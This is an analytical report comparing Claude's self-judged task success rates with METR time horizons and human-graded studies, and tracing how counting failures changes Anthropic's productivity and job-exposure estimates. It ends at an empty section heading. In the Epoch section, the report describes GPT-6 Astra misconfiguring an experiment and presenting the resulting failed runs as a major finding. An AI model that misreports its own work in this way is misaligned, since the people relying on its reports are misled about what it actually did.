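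The Anthropic and METR results do not support each other on the size of the decline or the task length at which success reaches 50%. Some differences between the methods make Anthropic's figure longer and others make it shorter. Nobody has measured how far these differences cancel out, so similar results could mean that both methods are accurate or that their errors happen to balance. The 19-hour figure also does not show that METR underestimates Claude, because a different curve, several small tasks counted as one long task, and help from users could each account for much of the gap.

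Data from inside other AI companies suggest that models do worse in real use than on METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons on METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and extrapolated their METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability.

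METR's results can fit with Anthropic's if success declines more gradually in real use than in tests. With a gradual decline, success falls to 80% at a very short task length and to 50% at a very long one. In the logistic illustration for Claude.ai, those lengths are about 2 minutes and 350 hours. Claude would then look far worse in real use than in METR's tests at the 80% threshold, and far better at the 50% threshold.

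### Horizons of newer models

METR's tasks are better suited than Anthropic's traffic to comparing models, because the tasks stay the same, while users may bring harder work to a stronger model. Sonnet 4.5 is now far behind newer models on METR's measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the models had nearly exhausted the task set and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

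By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's assessment on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

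| Model | METR published | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About 2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | About 5.9 hours | Metavert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

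A 40-hour week is about 20 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

The November update also included work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many of the requests in Anthropic's samples, such as advice or a plan for a new business, have no answer that a program could check, so even a week-long horizon on METR's software tasks would not show how often Claude succeeds at them.

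## Do studies graded by people find the same decline?

When people grade the work, AI still tends to succeed less often on longer tasks, but the decline is shallow, and in some kinds of work it disappears. The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers from people with experience of the work. On its fitted curve, success falls from about 65% for half-hour tasks to 59% for five-hour tasks. Anthropic's API figures fall from around 60% to 45% over roughly the same range.

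### How workers graded the answers

Like Anthropic, Mertens and colleagues started from the O\*NET database. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. For each example, five of 41 models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, so all predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final data cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings.

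The graders were US residents on Prolific, an online survey platform, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that the example was realistic and typical of the task, then rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the initial data for reasons such as failed attention checks, repetitive ratings and implausible time estimates.

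Graders scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use as it stands, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success, so if the charity analyst asked for a letter to tenants and had to correct one date before sending it, the letter would fail.

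The graders also estimated how long each task would take a person, nearly always after reading the answers. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ranged from half an hour to 25 hours.

Claude doesn't grade its own work in this design, but two other problems with Anthropic's method remain. The graders read the answers without using them, so they could also miss errors that appear only later. The same person supplied both the time and the rating, so errors in the two may be related.

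### A shallower decline than in the API sample

Success in the workers' ratings follows a logistic curve, like the one METR uses. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.27. At the average success rate of 60%, such an increase lowers the rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

Comparing half-hour tasks with five-hour tasks puts Anthropic's trends in the same units. The table is again based on the assumptions that API tasks under an hour take half an hour on average, and that the Claude.ai line passes through 67% success at 3.1 hours and 50% at 19 hours.

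| | Success at half an hour | Success at five hours | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | 60% | 45% | −0.61 |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | 70% | 65% | −0.22 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 65% | 59% | −0.27 |

The workers' ratings show about the same decline as the Claude.ai data and less than half the decline in the API sample. Since the model had no part in judging success or task length here, the ratings support Anthropic's claim that success falls as tasks get longer, but they don't support a fall as steep as the API's.

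The large amount of coding in the API sample does not seem to explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve for each group of occupations, and the slope for computer and mathematical work was −0.29, close to the overall figure.

The results also weaken Anthropic's explanation that the Claude.ai line is so flat because chat users can correct Claude along the way. The models in the MIT study gave one answer with no chance to revise it, as in an API record, and success still declined slowly. Conversation may help on long tasks, but it isn't necessary for a flat line. Unlike API records, which may be fragments of larger jobs, every example in the study came with complete information.

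The choice of tasks could also have made the curve too flat. Mertens and colleagues left out work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Long jobs often involve all of these, and each adds chances to go wrong. The 700-word limit probably made the curve too steep, because it would hurt answers to long tasks most. But 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit may not have mattered much.

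Part of the decline reflects differences between occupations. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope flattened from −0.27 to −0.17. In half of the 22 occupational groups, they found no clear decline. Some of those groups have too few ratings to show whether success declines. Legal work, which had the lowest success rate (49.8%), had only 600 ratings, and its slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5. Healthcare practitioners had over 5,000 ratings and a slope of −0.06, so success there probably falls more slowly than average.

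Mertens and colleagues calculated a much steeper decline in METR's data, with a slope of −1.08. Near a 50% success rate, a tenfold increase in task length would lower success by about 26 percentage points. METR's set includes very short tasks that models nearly always get right, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed the slope to −0.99. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. In METR's software and research tasks, one mistake can ruin the result, while a marketing plan with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

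### Could errors in the reported times hide a steeper fall?

The workers estimated task times rather than recording them, and random errors in task length flatten a trend. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect by assuming that the true slope was METR's −1.08 and adding random errors to the reported times. The slope shrank to −0.27 only when half of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 5.5. They call this implausibly large, though they accept that errors may have flattened the curve somewhat.

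The simulation probably overstates how robust the result is, because it adds errors to the reported times as if those times were correct. If the reported times already contain errors, the true times must vary less than the reported ones, so smaller errors are enough to flatten the slope.

The formula for random error given earlier gives a rough estimate of how large the errors would have to be. To shrink a slope from −1.08 to −0.27, a quarter of its size, they would have to make up three quarters of the variance in the reported times. Judging by their range from half an hour to 25 hours, the reported times have a standard deviation of about 0.66 on a logarithmic scale (base 10). The errors would then have a standard deviation of about 0.57, or a median error of a factor of 2.4. To shrink a slope of −0.61, the API's figure, to −0.27, the median error would have to be a factor of about 2.2.

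Errors of that size are still large, but people could make them. A worker who reads a 150-word description has to guess how much checking, searching and rewriting the job would take, and one worker may guess two hours for a report while another guesses five. So the true decline may be steeper than −0.27, and we can't rule out a decline like the API's from the ratings alone.

### Newer models improved at every length

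Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models of each period rose from 60% to over 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Across tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, it rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

The slope barely changed between models from 2023 and 2024 (−0.27) and those from 2025 (−0.28), so newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, in contrast to a crashing wave, in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones, however, was greatest on short tasks, with slopes of −0.32 for larger models and −0.23 for smaller ones.

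If the slope stays the same as models improve, added length will lower the success rate by fewer percentage points. Making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate by 6.6 points, but a 90% rate by less than 3. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on most of their tasks. They describe this as an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

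They also calculate that the length of task models can handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but they put little weight on that figure because it depends so much on the slope. A flatter slope makes the same gain in success look like faster growth in task length. Among the leading models, the log odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year. With their estimated slope of −0.31 for those models, that gain offsets a 22-fold increase in task length. With METR's slope, it would offset only a 2.4-fold increase, and the doubling time would be about nine and a half months.

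### What happens when people's times are recorded?

Two 2026 studies used recorded human times instead of estimates, and they disagree about whether AI does worse on longer work.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. At least two people did each task without AI, and the recorded time is the average of the two fastest acceptable attempts. Tasks took 2.3 hours on average, and the longest took 8.4 hours. Code graded the files against detailed checklists, and experts compared its scores with their own, item by item, until the two agreed well enough. A file that failed a basic check, such as whether it opened, scored zero.

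Zhou and colleagues report that scores fell for both people and models as tasks got longer, but more sharply for the models. Longer tasks give anyone more chances to miss something, so a lower success rate on them may not be a weakness specific to AI. Anthropic's figures include no human comparison. If a competent person would also fail more often at five-hour tasks, the drop from 60% to 45% overstates how much worse Claude gets relative to the person it might replace.

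The scores that Zhou and colleagues weighted by human time show how large the decline in the office tasks is. If these are averages of each task's score multiplied by its hours, dividing them by the mean task time of 2.3 hours gives an average in which longer tasks count for more.

| | Average score | Average with long tasks counting more |
|---|---|---|
| People (best attempt at each task) | 27.8 | 23.4 |
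| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |

Not every AI model declined more sharply than people did. GLM-5.2 lost more than a quarter of its score and people lost about a sixth, but Qwen3.7-Plus lost about the same share as people and MiniMax M3 lost very little. With only 100 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance. The study did not include any Claude model.

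The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and web apps, shows no decline. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI succeeds if its version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success was flat or rose slightly as the professional's time increased. The organisation concludes that time horizons don't suit such varied work. A model may fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some coding that takes a person hours.

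The low success rates make a decline hard to see, however. The best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded at 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. If Fable's success rate fell with project length as slowly as in the workers' ratings, it would drop only from about 16% to 12.5% when projects became ten times longer. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that evaluators graded 218 of the 240 projects for Fable, and that number is too small to detect such a change. The projects are also much longer than most tasks people bring to Claude. Their median length is 11.5 hours, according to the same report, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that take between half an hour and five hours.

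### How the definition of success changes the result

The success rate depends on the standard used. In the MIT study, at least 90% of the answers scored 4 or more, meaning they were useful at least after editing. Only 60% were usable without editing, 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% were better than that. Anthropic's question, whether Claude completed the task, leaves unclear where on such a scale success begins. A judge that accepted answers in need of light editing would report a much higher rate than one that did not.

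The slope changed much less than the level. The table uses the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted for each standard.

| Standard | Half-hour tasks | Five-hour tasks | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 65% | 59% | About 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker | 55% | 48% | About 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 30% | 26% | Less than a second |

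A 50% time horizon means little when success barely falls as tasks get longer, as the last column shows. Raising the standard for success by one point on a nine-point scale cuts the horizon from 100 hours to under three, although the success rate drops by only about ten percentage points. Anthropic's 19-hour estimate for Claude.ai has the same weakness.

A standard can also change the slope, because longer tasks usually have more requirements. Suppose a short task has 5 requirements and a long one has 20, and that a model and a professional each have a 95% chance of meeting any one requirement, independently of the other requirements.

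| Standard (invented example) | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requirements met | 95% | 95% |
| No more than one requirement missed | 98% | 74% |
| At least as good as the professional | 82% | 66% |
| Every requirement met | 77% | 36% |

The model is equally reliable in every row, yet its success falls by about 40 points under the strictest standard. It falls less when one missed requirement is allowed, and not at all when partial success counts. It also falls less when the model is compared with a professional, because the professional makes more mistakes on the long task too. This may be one reason the freelance projects show no decline.

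Matching an expert also becomes harder as more professionals use AI, even if the models stay the same. GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, compares a model's work with an expert's. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.2 on 220 of these tasks and compared its work with that of experts who worked alone and experts who used AI. GLM-5.2 matched or beat the experts who used AI only about half as often as it did those who worked alone. The judge was a language model that agreed with human experts on just 23 of 32 comparisons, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

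### Do the leading models meet a professional standard?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), people graded the work of six models. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

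*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains in its account of an earlier round that a score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and that only 100% would justify handing the task over. Epoch's scores are therefore not success rates in Anthropic's sense. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so their success rate measured by finished tasks was zero.

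The missing third can also be the most important part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about what the models could do. A reader who checked only that the experiment had run and the report was complete might well have passed the work. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement.

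Epoch's results therefore don't contradict the 67% that Anthropic measured on Claude.ai with a much older model. Claude had completed the charity analyst's task once the program finally merged her lists. An employer might also expect the program to handle next month's lists, warn about duplicate names and be clear to a colleague, all without the analyst having to point out the missing rows.

Epoch's test can't show whether success falls as tasks get longer. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and they differed in much more than length. The selection of tasks also keeps the results low. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, models will continue to fail most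 of the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the staff's work.

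## How do estimates of productivity and job exposure change when failures count?

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI could add to annual US productivity growth falls from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 on Claude.ai data and 1.0 on API data when failures count. Counting failures also changes which jobs look most exposed to AI. Both results depend on Claude's judgements of its own success, and the productivity figures also assume that a failed attempt wastes no time.

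### Do complex tasks still gain more?

Anthropic measures Claude's benefit as a speedup, which is the time a person would need alone divided by the time they need with Claude. Cutting an hour's work to ten minutes is a speedup of 6. Claude estimates both times. On Claude.ai, Appel and colleagues found an average speedup of 9 for tasks whose prompts require 12 years of schooling and 12 for those that require 16 years.

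Speedups were even higher on the API at every level of schooling. Appel and colleagues suggest this is because each record has only one response and businesses pick tasks that suit automation. The API speedups are also harder to interpret. Claude estimated that the user spent an average of 5 minutes on an API task, compared with 15 in chat, but there may be no user reading or typing when a company's software sends the request.

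Claude succeeds slightly less often on prompts that need more schooling, so complex tasks could lose their advantage in speedup once failures count. Appel and colleagues tested this by excluding tasks with low success rates and, separately, by discounting each speedup by the chance of success. Complex tasks still had larger speedups with both methods, though Anthropic says in its summary that the trend was weaker.

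The table is a rough check based on the published figures, with a 70% success rate for the simpler tasks and 66% for the college-level ones. The 70% rate is for tasks below high-school level, so it is probably a little too high for prompts that need 12 years of schooling. The table uses a logarithm because Anthropic's national estimate does.

| | 12 years of schooling | 16 years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
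| Speedup | 9 | 12 |
| Success rate used | 70% | 66% |
| Natural logarithm of speedup | 2.20 | 2.48 |
| Success rate × logarithm | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Total time if the user redoes every failure by hand | 41% of working alone | 42% of working alone |
| Net speedup in that case | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Multiplying the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate cuts the lead of complex tasks from 13% to 7%. If users have to redo every failure by hand, the lead disappears. At a speedup of 9, an attempt with Claude takes 11% of the time the user would need to do the job alone. In 30% of cases the attempt fails and the user then does the whole job, so the average total is 41% of the time needed without Claude.

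Making Claude faster would hardly help in that situation. Even if it answered instantly and nobody had to type a prompt, a 34% failure rate would limit the net speedup to 2.9. Raising the success rate from 66% to 80% at the current speed would increase the net speedup to 3.5.

Whether complex tasks gain more therefore depends on how much work it takes to repair a failure. With the figures in the table, they gain more as long as a repair takes less than about 70% of the time needed to do the job by hand. Many repairs probably do, since at least 90% of the AI answers that workers graded for Mertens and colleagues were useful after editing. But if Claude's judgements understate the gap in success rates by half, so that the true gap is 8 points instead of 4, the threshold falls to about 35%.

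### From one task to the whole economy

Anthropic first made its national estimate in the November 2025 productivity study. It had Claude estimate how many hours a week workers in each occupation spend on each of their O\*NET tasks. For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic then took the logarithm of each task's speedup, entered zero for tasks that did not appear in its data, and combined them:

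total gain = sum over occupations of [share of US wages × sum over tasks of (share of working time × log speedup)]

Suppose an occupation earns 2% of all US wages and spends a quarter of its time on a task that Claude speeds up ninefold. That task would raise the country's labour productivity (output per worker) by about 1.1% (0.02 × 0.25 × 2.20, where 2.20 is the natural log of 9). Anthropic assumes it takes ten years for everyone to adopt AI, so the task would add about 0.11 percentage points a year.

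Hulten's theorem is the justification for adding up tasks in this way. Under the theorem, making one part of an economy more efficient raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size, provided the economy is competitive and has no distortions. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, so it is less reliable for a change as large as a ninefold speedup.

The gains across all occupations added up to 1.8 percentage points a year, which would double the growth rate of US labour productivity, about 1.8% a year since 2019. Anthropic describes the figure as an exercise and not a prediction, because it assumes that the models and the ways people use them won't improve over the decade. It also leaves out any gains from reorganising companies around AI or from faster scientific research.

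In the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation, except that they multiplied each task's log speedup by its success rate before adding up the results.

| | Before counting failures | After counting failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 1.8 points a year | 1.2 points | One third |
| API | 1.8 points a year | 1.0 points | 44% |

The reduction on Claude.ai is consistent with an average success rate of 67%. On the API, the fall from 1.8 to 1.0 implies an average success rate of about 56%, well above the 49% for all API records. The national estimate weights tasks by working time and wages rather than by number of records, so the low success rate on the most common API tasks reduces it less.

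The API and Claude.ai estimates were the same before the adjustment. API use is concentrated in fewer occupations, which lowers its estimate, but its larger speedups offset this.

The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* overstates the change, although the article gives the correct figures. The estimate fell by a third on one platform and by somewhat less than half on the other. Appel and colleagues encouraged the simpler version. They write in the overview of their productivity chapter that adjusting for reliability "roughly halves" the gains, and they give only the lower estimate there, 1.0 percentage point a year. Even that would be a large gain. They calculate that it would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

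### What does a failure cost?

When Anthropic multiplies by the success rate, it counts a failed task as neither a gain nor a loss. Appel and colleagues offer one justification. If each task consists of smaller pieces, and workers use AI only for those where it works, the success rate can stand for the share of the task that AI speeds up.

That would be reasonable if people knew in advance where Claude would succeed. But the success rates come from tasks people brought to Claude, and in a third of the chats it failed after the user had spent time on the attempt.

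If users had to redo every failure by hand, the 1.8 points would shrink to roughly 0.6 or 0.7 on Claude.ai and 0.4 on the API. These figures are rough because they apply typical speedups to every task. The speedup used is 9 to 12 times for Claude.ai and 20 times for the API, where tasks average 1.7 hours without AI and 5 minutes with it. The figures are also pessimistic for failures that need only a small correction.

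Counting the time needed to redo failed tasks brings Claude's estimates closer to experimental results. Speedups of 9 and 12 times mean time savings of 89% and 92%, while a net speedup of 2.4 times means a saving of 58%. The randomised trials that Anthropic cites in its productivity study found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases people took longer with AI. Most of those trials used older models, so some of the remaining difference may be due to real improvements in the models.

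Checking takes time even when Claude succeeds. Anthropic's prompt for estimating time with AI instructs Claude to include the time users spend reviewing answers and, where relevant, running code outside the conversation. But a transcript doesn't record how long these steps took. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot account for checking outside the chat and that its productivity estimates may therefore be too high.

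Users who can't tell a good answer from a bad one have to check every answer. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the job by hand, and users redo all the failures, the net speedup falls from about 2.4 to just under 2.

Anthropic's own employees have a lot of AI output to check. By August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Output per person still rose, with more code, sales and processed contracts, so checking has limited the gains without cancelling them. But few other companies use AI this heavily.

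Errors that nobody notices could waste more time than failures that users spot. Suppose a job like the charity analyst's takes her two hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude, which saves 105 minutes. If one such job in ten contains a mistake that later takes 20 hours to fix, the mistakes add an average of 120 minutes per job, and she would have spent less time overall working alone. Multiplying by the success rate would not capture this loss if the judge missed the mistake too.

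### When faster tasks run into slower ones

Teachers who plan lessons faster still have to teach the class. Appel and colleagues examine this problem using the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1, their estimate stays at the original 1.8 points. Below 1, the tasks that AI does not speed up become bottlenecks, while above 1, workers can specialise in the tasks AI speeds up most.

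Within each occupation, they combine the tasks with this formula, where *s* is a task's speedup and *σ* is the elasticity:

occupation's speedup = [sum of (time share × *s*^*ρ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Suppose a teacher spends 20% of her time planning lessons, and Claude makes the planning ten times as fast but cannot help with anything else. At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and the formula gives the speedup for doing the same mix of work as before. Planning now takes 2% of her original time and everything else still takes 80%, so she finishes in 82% of the time and her productivity rises by 22%.

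At an elasticity of 1, the teacher's productivity rises by 58%, although Claude frees only 18% of her hours. The calculation assumes that she still spends a fifth of her week on planning, that she produces ten times as many lesson plans, and that the extra plans are valuable. This is hard to believe for a teacher but may be closer to the truth for a programmer with a long list of features to build.

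The table shows how failures change the result, using a success rate of 67%.

| Elasticity (invented example) | Every attempt succeeds | Anthropic's success adjustment | Teacher redoes failures by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | +19% | +13% |
| 1 | +58% | +36% | +18% |
| 1.5 | +86% | +46% | +21% |

Failures matter less when a job has bottlenecks, because most of the teacher's remaining time goes to work Claude didn't help with. Appel and colleagues found the same in the real data. At an elasticity of 0.5, the national estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points a year before they counted failures, and 0.8 on Claude.ai and 0.6 on the API afterwards. At an elasticity of 1.5, it was 2.2 to 2.6 points before they counted failures.

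Nobody knows the right elasticity, which surely differs between jobs, and Appel and colleagues don't choose one. The estimates differ much less if people have to redo the tasks Claude fails, since the teacher's gain then varies only from 13% to 21%.

### How rare tasks could nearly triple the estimate

The choice of which tasks to include affects the national estimate more than counting failures does. Appel and colleagues include only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a million. They note in a footnote that including every task with at least 15 would raise the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 5. If Claude succeeded at the added tasks about as often as at the others, the estimate would still be above 3 after adjusting for success.

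The January 2026 Economic Index uses a threshold of 200 because it reproduces the 1.8 from the productivity study. In that study's smaller sample, the privacy minimum of 15 conversations was a similar share of the total. The choice makes the two studies comparable, but it means the second 1.8 doesn't independently confirm the first.

There is a good argument for leaving rare tasks out, because the method assumes that Claude's average speedup for a task would apply wherever anyone in the United States does that task. If 60,000 conversations involve correcting software, this assumption is bold but a sensible starting point. Fifteen conversations matched to a nursing task show only that a few people found a use for Claude in something similar. But counting every rare task as zero surely makes the estimate too low.

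### Why another economist's estimate is so much lower

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares his estimate with Anthropic's and attributes the entire difference to the speedups each assumes. Acemoglu relied on two experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which AI cut task time by about 27% on average, a speedup of roughly 1.4.

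The speedups explain a large part of the difference, but not all of it. Acemoglu also assumed that only about a quarter of the tasks AI can do would be worth doing with AI, given its cost, and this alone makes his estimate about four times smaller. Anthropic makes no such deduction because it reasons that people who use Claude for a task have already decided that doing so is worthwhile.

Anthropic's estimates also measure labour productivity, while Acemoglu's measures total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy uses labour and capital together. Anthropic converts its figures by multiplying them by 0.6, labour's share of income. Its success-adjusted estimates then become 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten to twelve times Acemoglu's figure.

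Adhikari writes that both estimates cover tasks worth about 18% to 20% of US wages. But ninefold speedups on tasks worth 18% of wages would add about 4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than the estimated 1.8. If the speedups are right, the tasks used for the 1.8-point estimate account for closer to 8% of wages, and Adhikari's range may include the rare tasks that Anthropic left out.

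Adhikari suggests three reasons why the speedups differ so much: people choose tasks that suit Claude, Claude estimates its own contribution, and models have improved since the experiments. Failures are another reason, because an experiment that times people until they finish includes the time they spend on failed attempts, while Anthropic divides one estimated time by another whether or not the task succeeded. If people redo the failed tasks by hand, Claude's speedup is about 2.4, much closer to the experiments' 1.4.

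Anthropic's later *Scenarios for our Economic Future* takes a different approach to such uncertainty. It lets readers enter how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they think people will use it, then calculates a possible US economy for 2030. It starts from assumptions about AI's abilities, whereas the January estimate started from tasks people had brought to Claude.

### Effective AI coverage

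Earlier Economic Index reports measured a job's exposure to AI by task coverage, the share of its O\*NET tasks that appear in the Claude data. The share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks covered rose from 36% in the first report to 49% by January 2026, and Anthropic found it almost unchanged in February. A task counts as covered if it has appeared in any of the reports, so the figure cannot fall.

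Task coverage ignores how much of the working day a task takes and whether Claude does it well. Appel and colleagues therefore introduced effective AI coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

effective AI coverage = sum over tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

Tasks that do not appear in the data count as zero. The success rates come only from Claude.ai. The table applies the formula to an invented office assistant at the housing charity.

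| Task | Share of time | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from tenants' forms | 50% | 80% | 40 points |
| Writing letters | 10% | 70% | 7 points |
| Answering the phone | 20% | Not in the data | 0 |
| Sorting the post | 10% | Not in the data | 0 |
| Ordering supplies | 10% | Not in the data | 0 |

Two of the assistant's five tasks appear in the data, so his task coverage is 40%, while his effective coverage is 47%. If he spent half his time on the phone and only 20% entering data, his task coverage would still be 40%, but his effective coverage would drop to 23%.

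To estimate working time, Appel and colleagues combine Claude's estimates of hours per week from the productivity study with O\*NET survey data on how often workers do each task. They describe the method only briefly. Hours per week already reflect how often a task comes up, so if Appel and colleagues multiplied them by frequency, common tasks would count for too much, and jobs dominated by one routine task would look more exposed than they are.

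### Which jobs move up and which move down?

Data entry workers have one of the highest effective coverages of any occupation, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the data. Copying information from documents takes up most of their time, and Claude does it well. Medical transcriptionists move up in the ranking for a similar reason.

Radiologists also move up. Their task coverage is low because Claude can't do the hands-on and administrative parts of their job, but it does well on their two largest tasks, reading scans and reporting on them.

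The radiology result shows that effective coverage doesn't measure how much time Claude saves. In the productivity study, Claude estimated that it saved only 20% of the time spent checking diagnostic images, probably because experts are already quick at it. Suppose a radiologist spends half her day on images and Claude succeeds at 80% of them. That adds 40 percentage points to her effective coverage but frees at most 10% of her day. Effective coverage also leaves out her responsibility for any tumour that Claude misses.

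Microbiologists look less exposed when failures count. Half of their tasks appear in the data, but Claude can't do the laboratory research with specialised equipment that takes up most of their time. Anthropic's summary also lists teachers and software developers among the jobs that look relatively less affected than task coverage suggests. For software developers, this is probably partly because Claude succeeded at only 61% of software conversations.

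Some of the difference between task coverage and effective coverage is unavoidable. If every task in a job appeared in the data and Claude succeeded at 67% of them, task coverage would be 100% and effective coverage 67%. Jobs with very high task coverage therefore nearly always have lower effective coverage, while a job with low task coverage can have higher effective coverage if its few covered tasks take up most of the working day. The order of occupations is more informative than the size of the drop.

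Appel and colleagues warn that it's unclear how Claude conversations relate to what happens at work. Claude probably replaces some manual data entry, but when a conversation matches the task of giving a lecture, the teacher still has to give the lecture. A high success rate on that task may mean only that Claude is good at explaining the subject to a student.

### Would AI leave people with less skilled work?

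Anthropic's estimate of how AI might change the skill level of jobs doesn't account for failures. Appel and colleagues trained a model to predict how many years of schooling each O\*NET task requires. The average was 13.2 years for all work in the economy and 14.4 for the tasks in the Claude data. When they removed these tasks from each job, the remaining work usually required less education.

Travel agents, for example, would lose planning itineraries (13.5 years of education) and calculating travel costs (13.4) but keep printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payments (11.5). Technical writers would also be left with less skilled work. Property managers would be left with more skilled work, because Claude covers record-keeping and rent reviews, while negotiating with architects and securing loans would remain.

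Removing a whole task assumes that Claude always succeeds at it. If a travel agent spent equal time on the four tasks above, removing the first two would lower the average schooling required from 12.6 years to about 11.8. If Claude failed at a third of the work in each of those two tasks and took over only the rest, the average would fall to about 12.2, so counting failures would roughly halve the loss of skill.

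Failures may also be more common in the most skilled parts of a job. Appel and colleagues mention this in their conclusion and suggest that AI could make professionals' expertise more valuable, since somebody has to understand and assess Claude's work. The four-point difference in success between simple and college-level prompts is too small to produce a strong effect on its own. The effect would be stronger if human experts were much better than Claude at spotting errors in complex work.

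### Does Anthropic's newer measure count failures?

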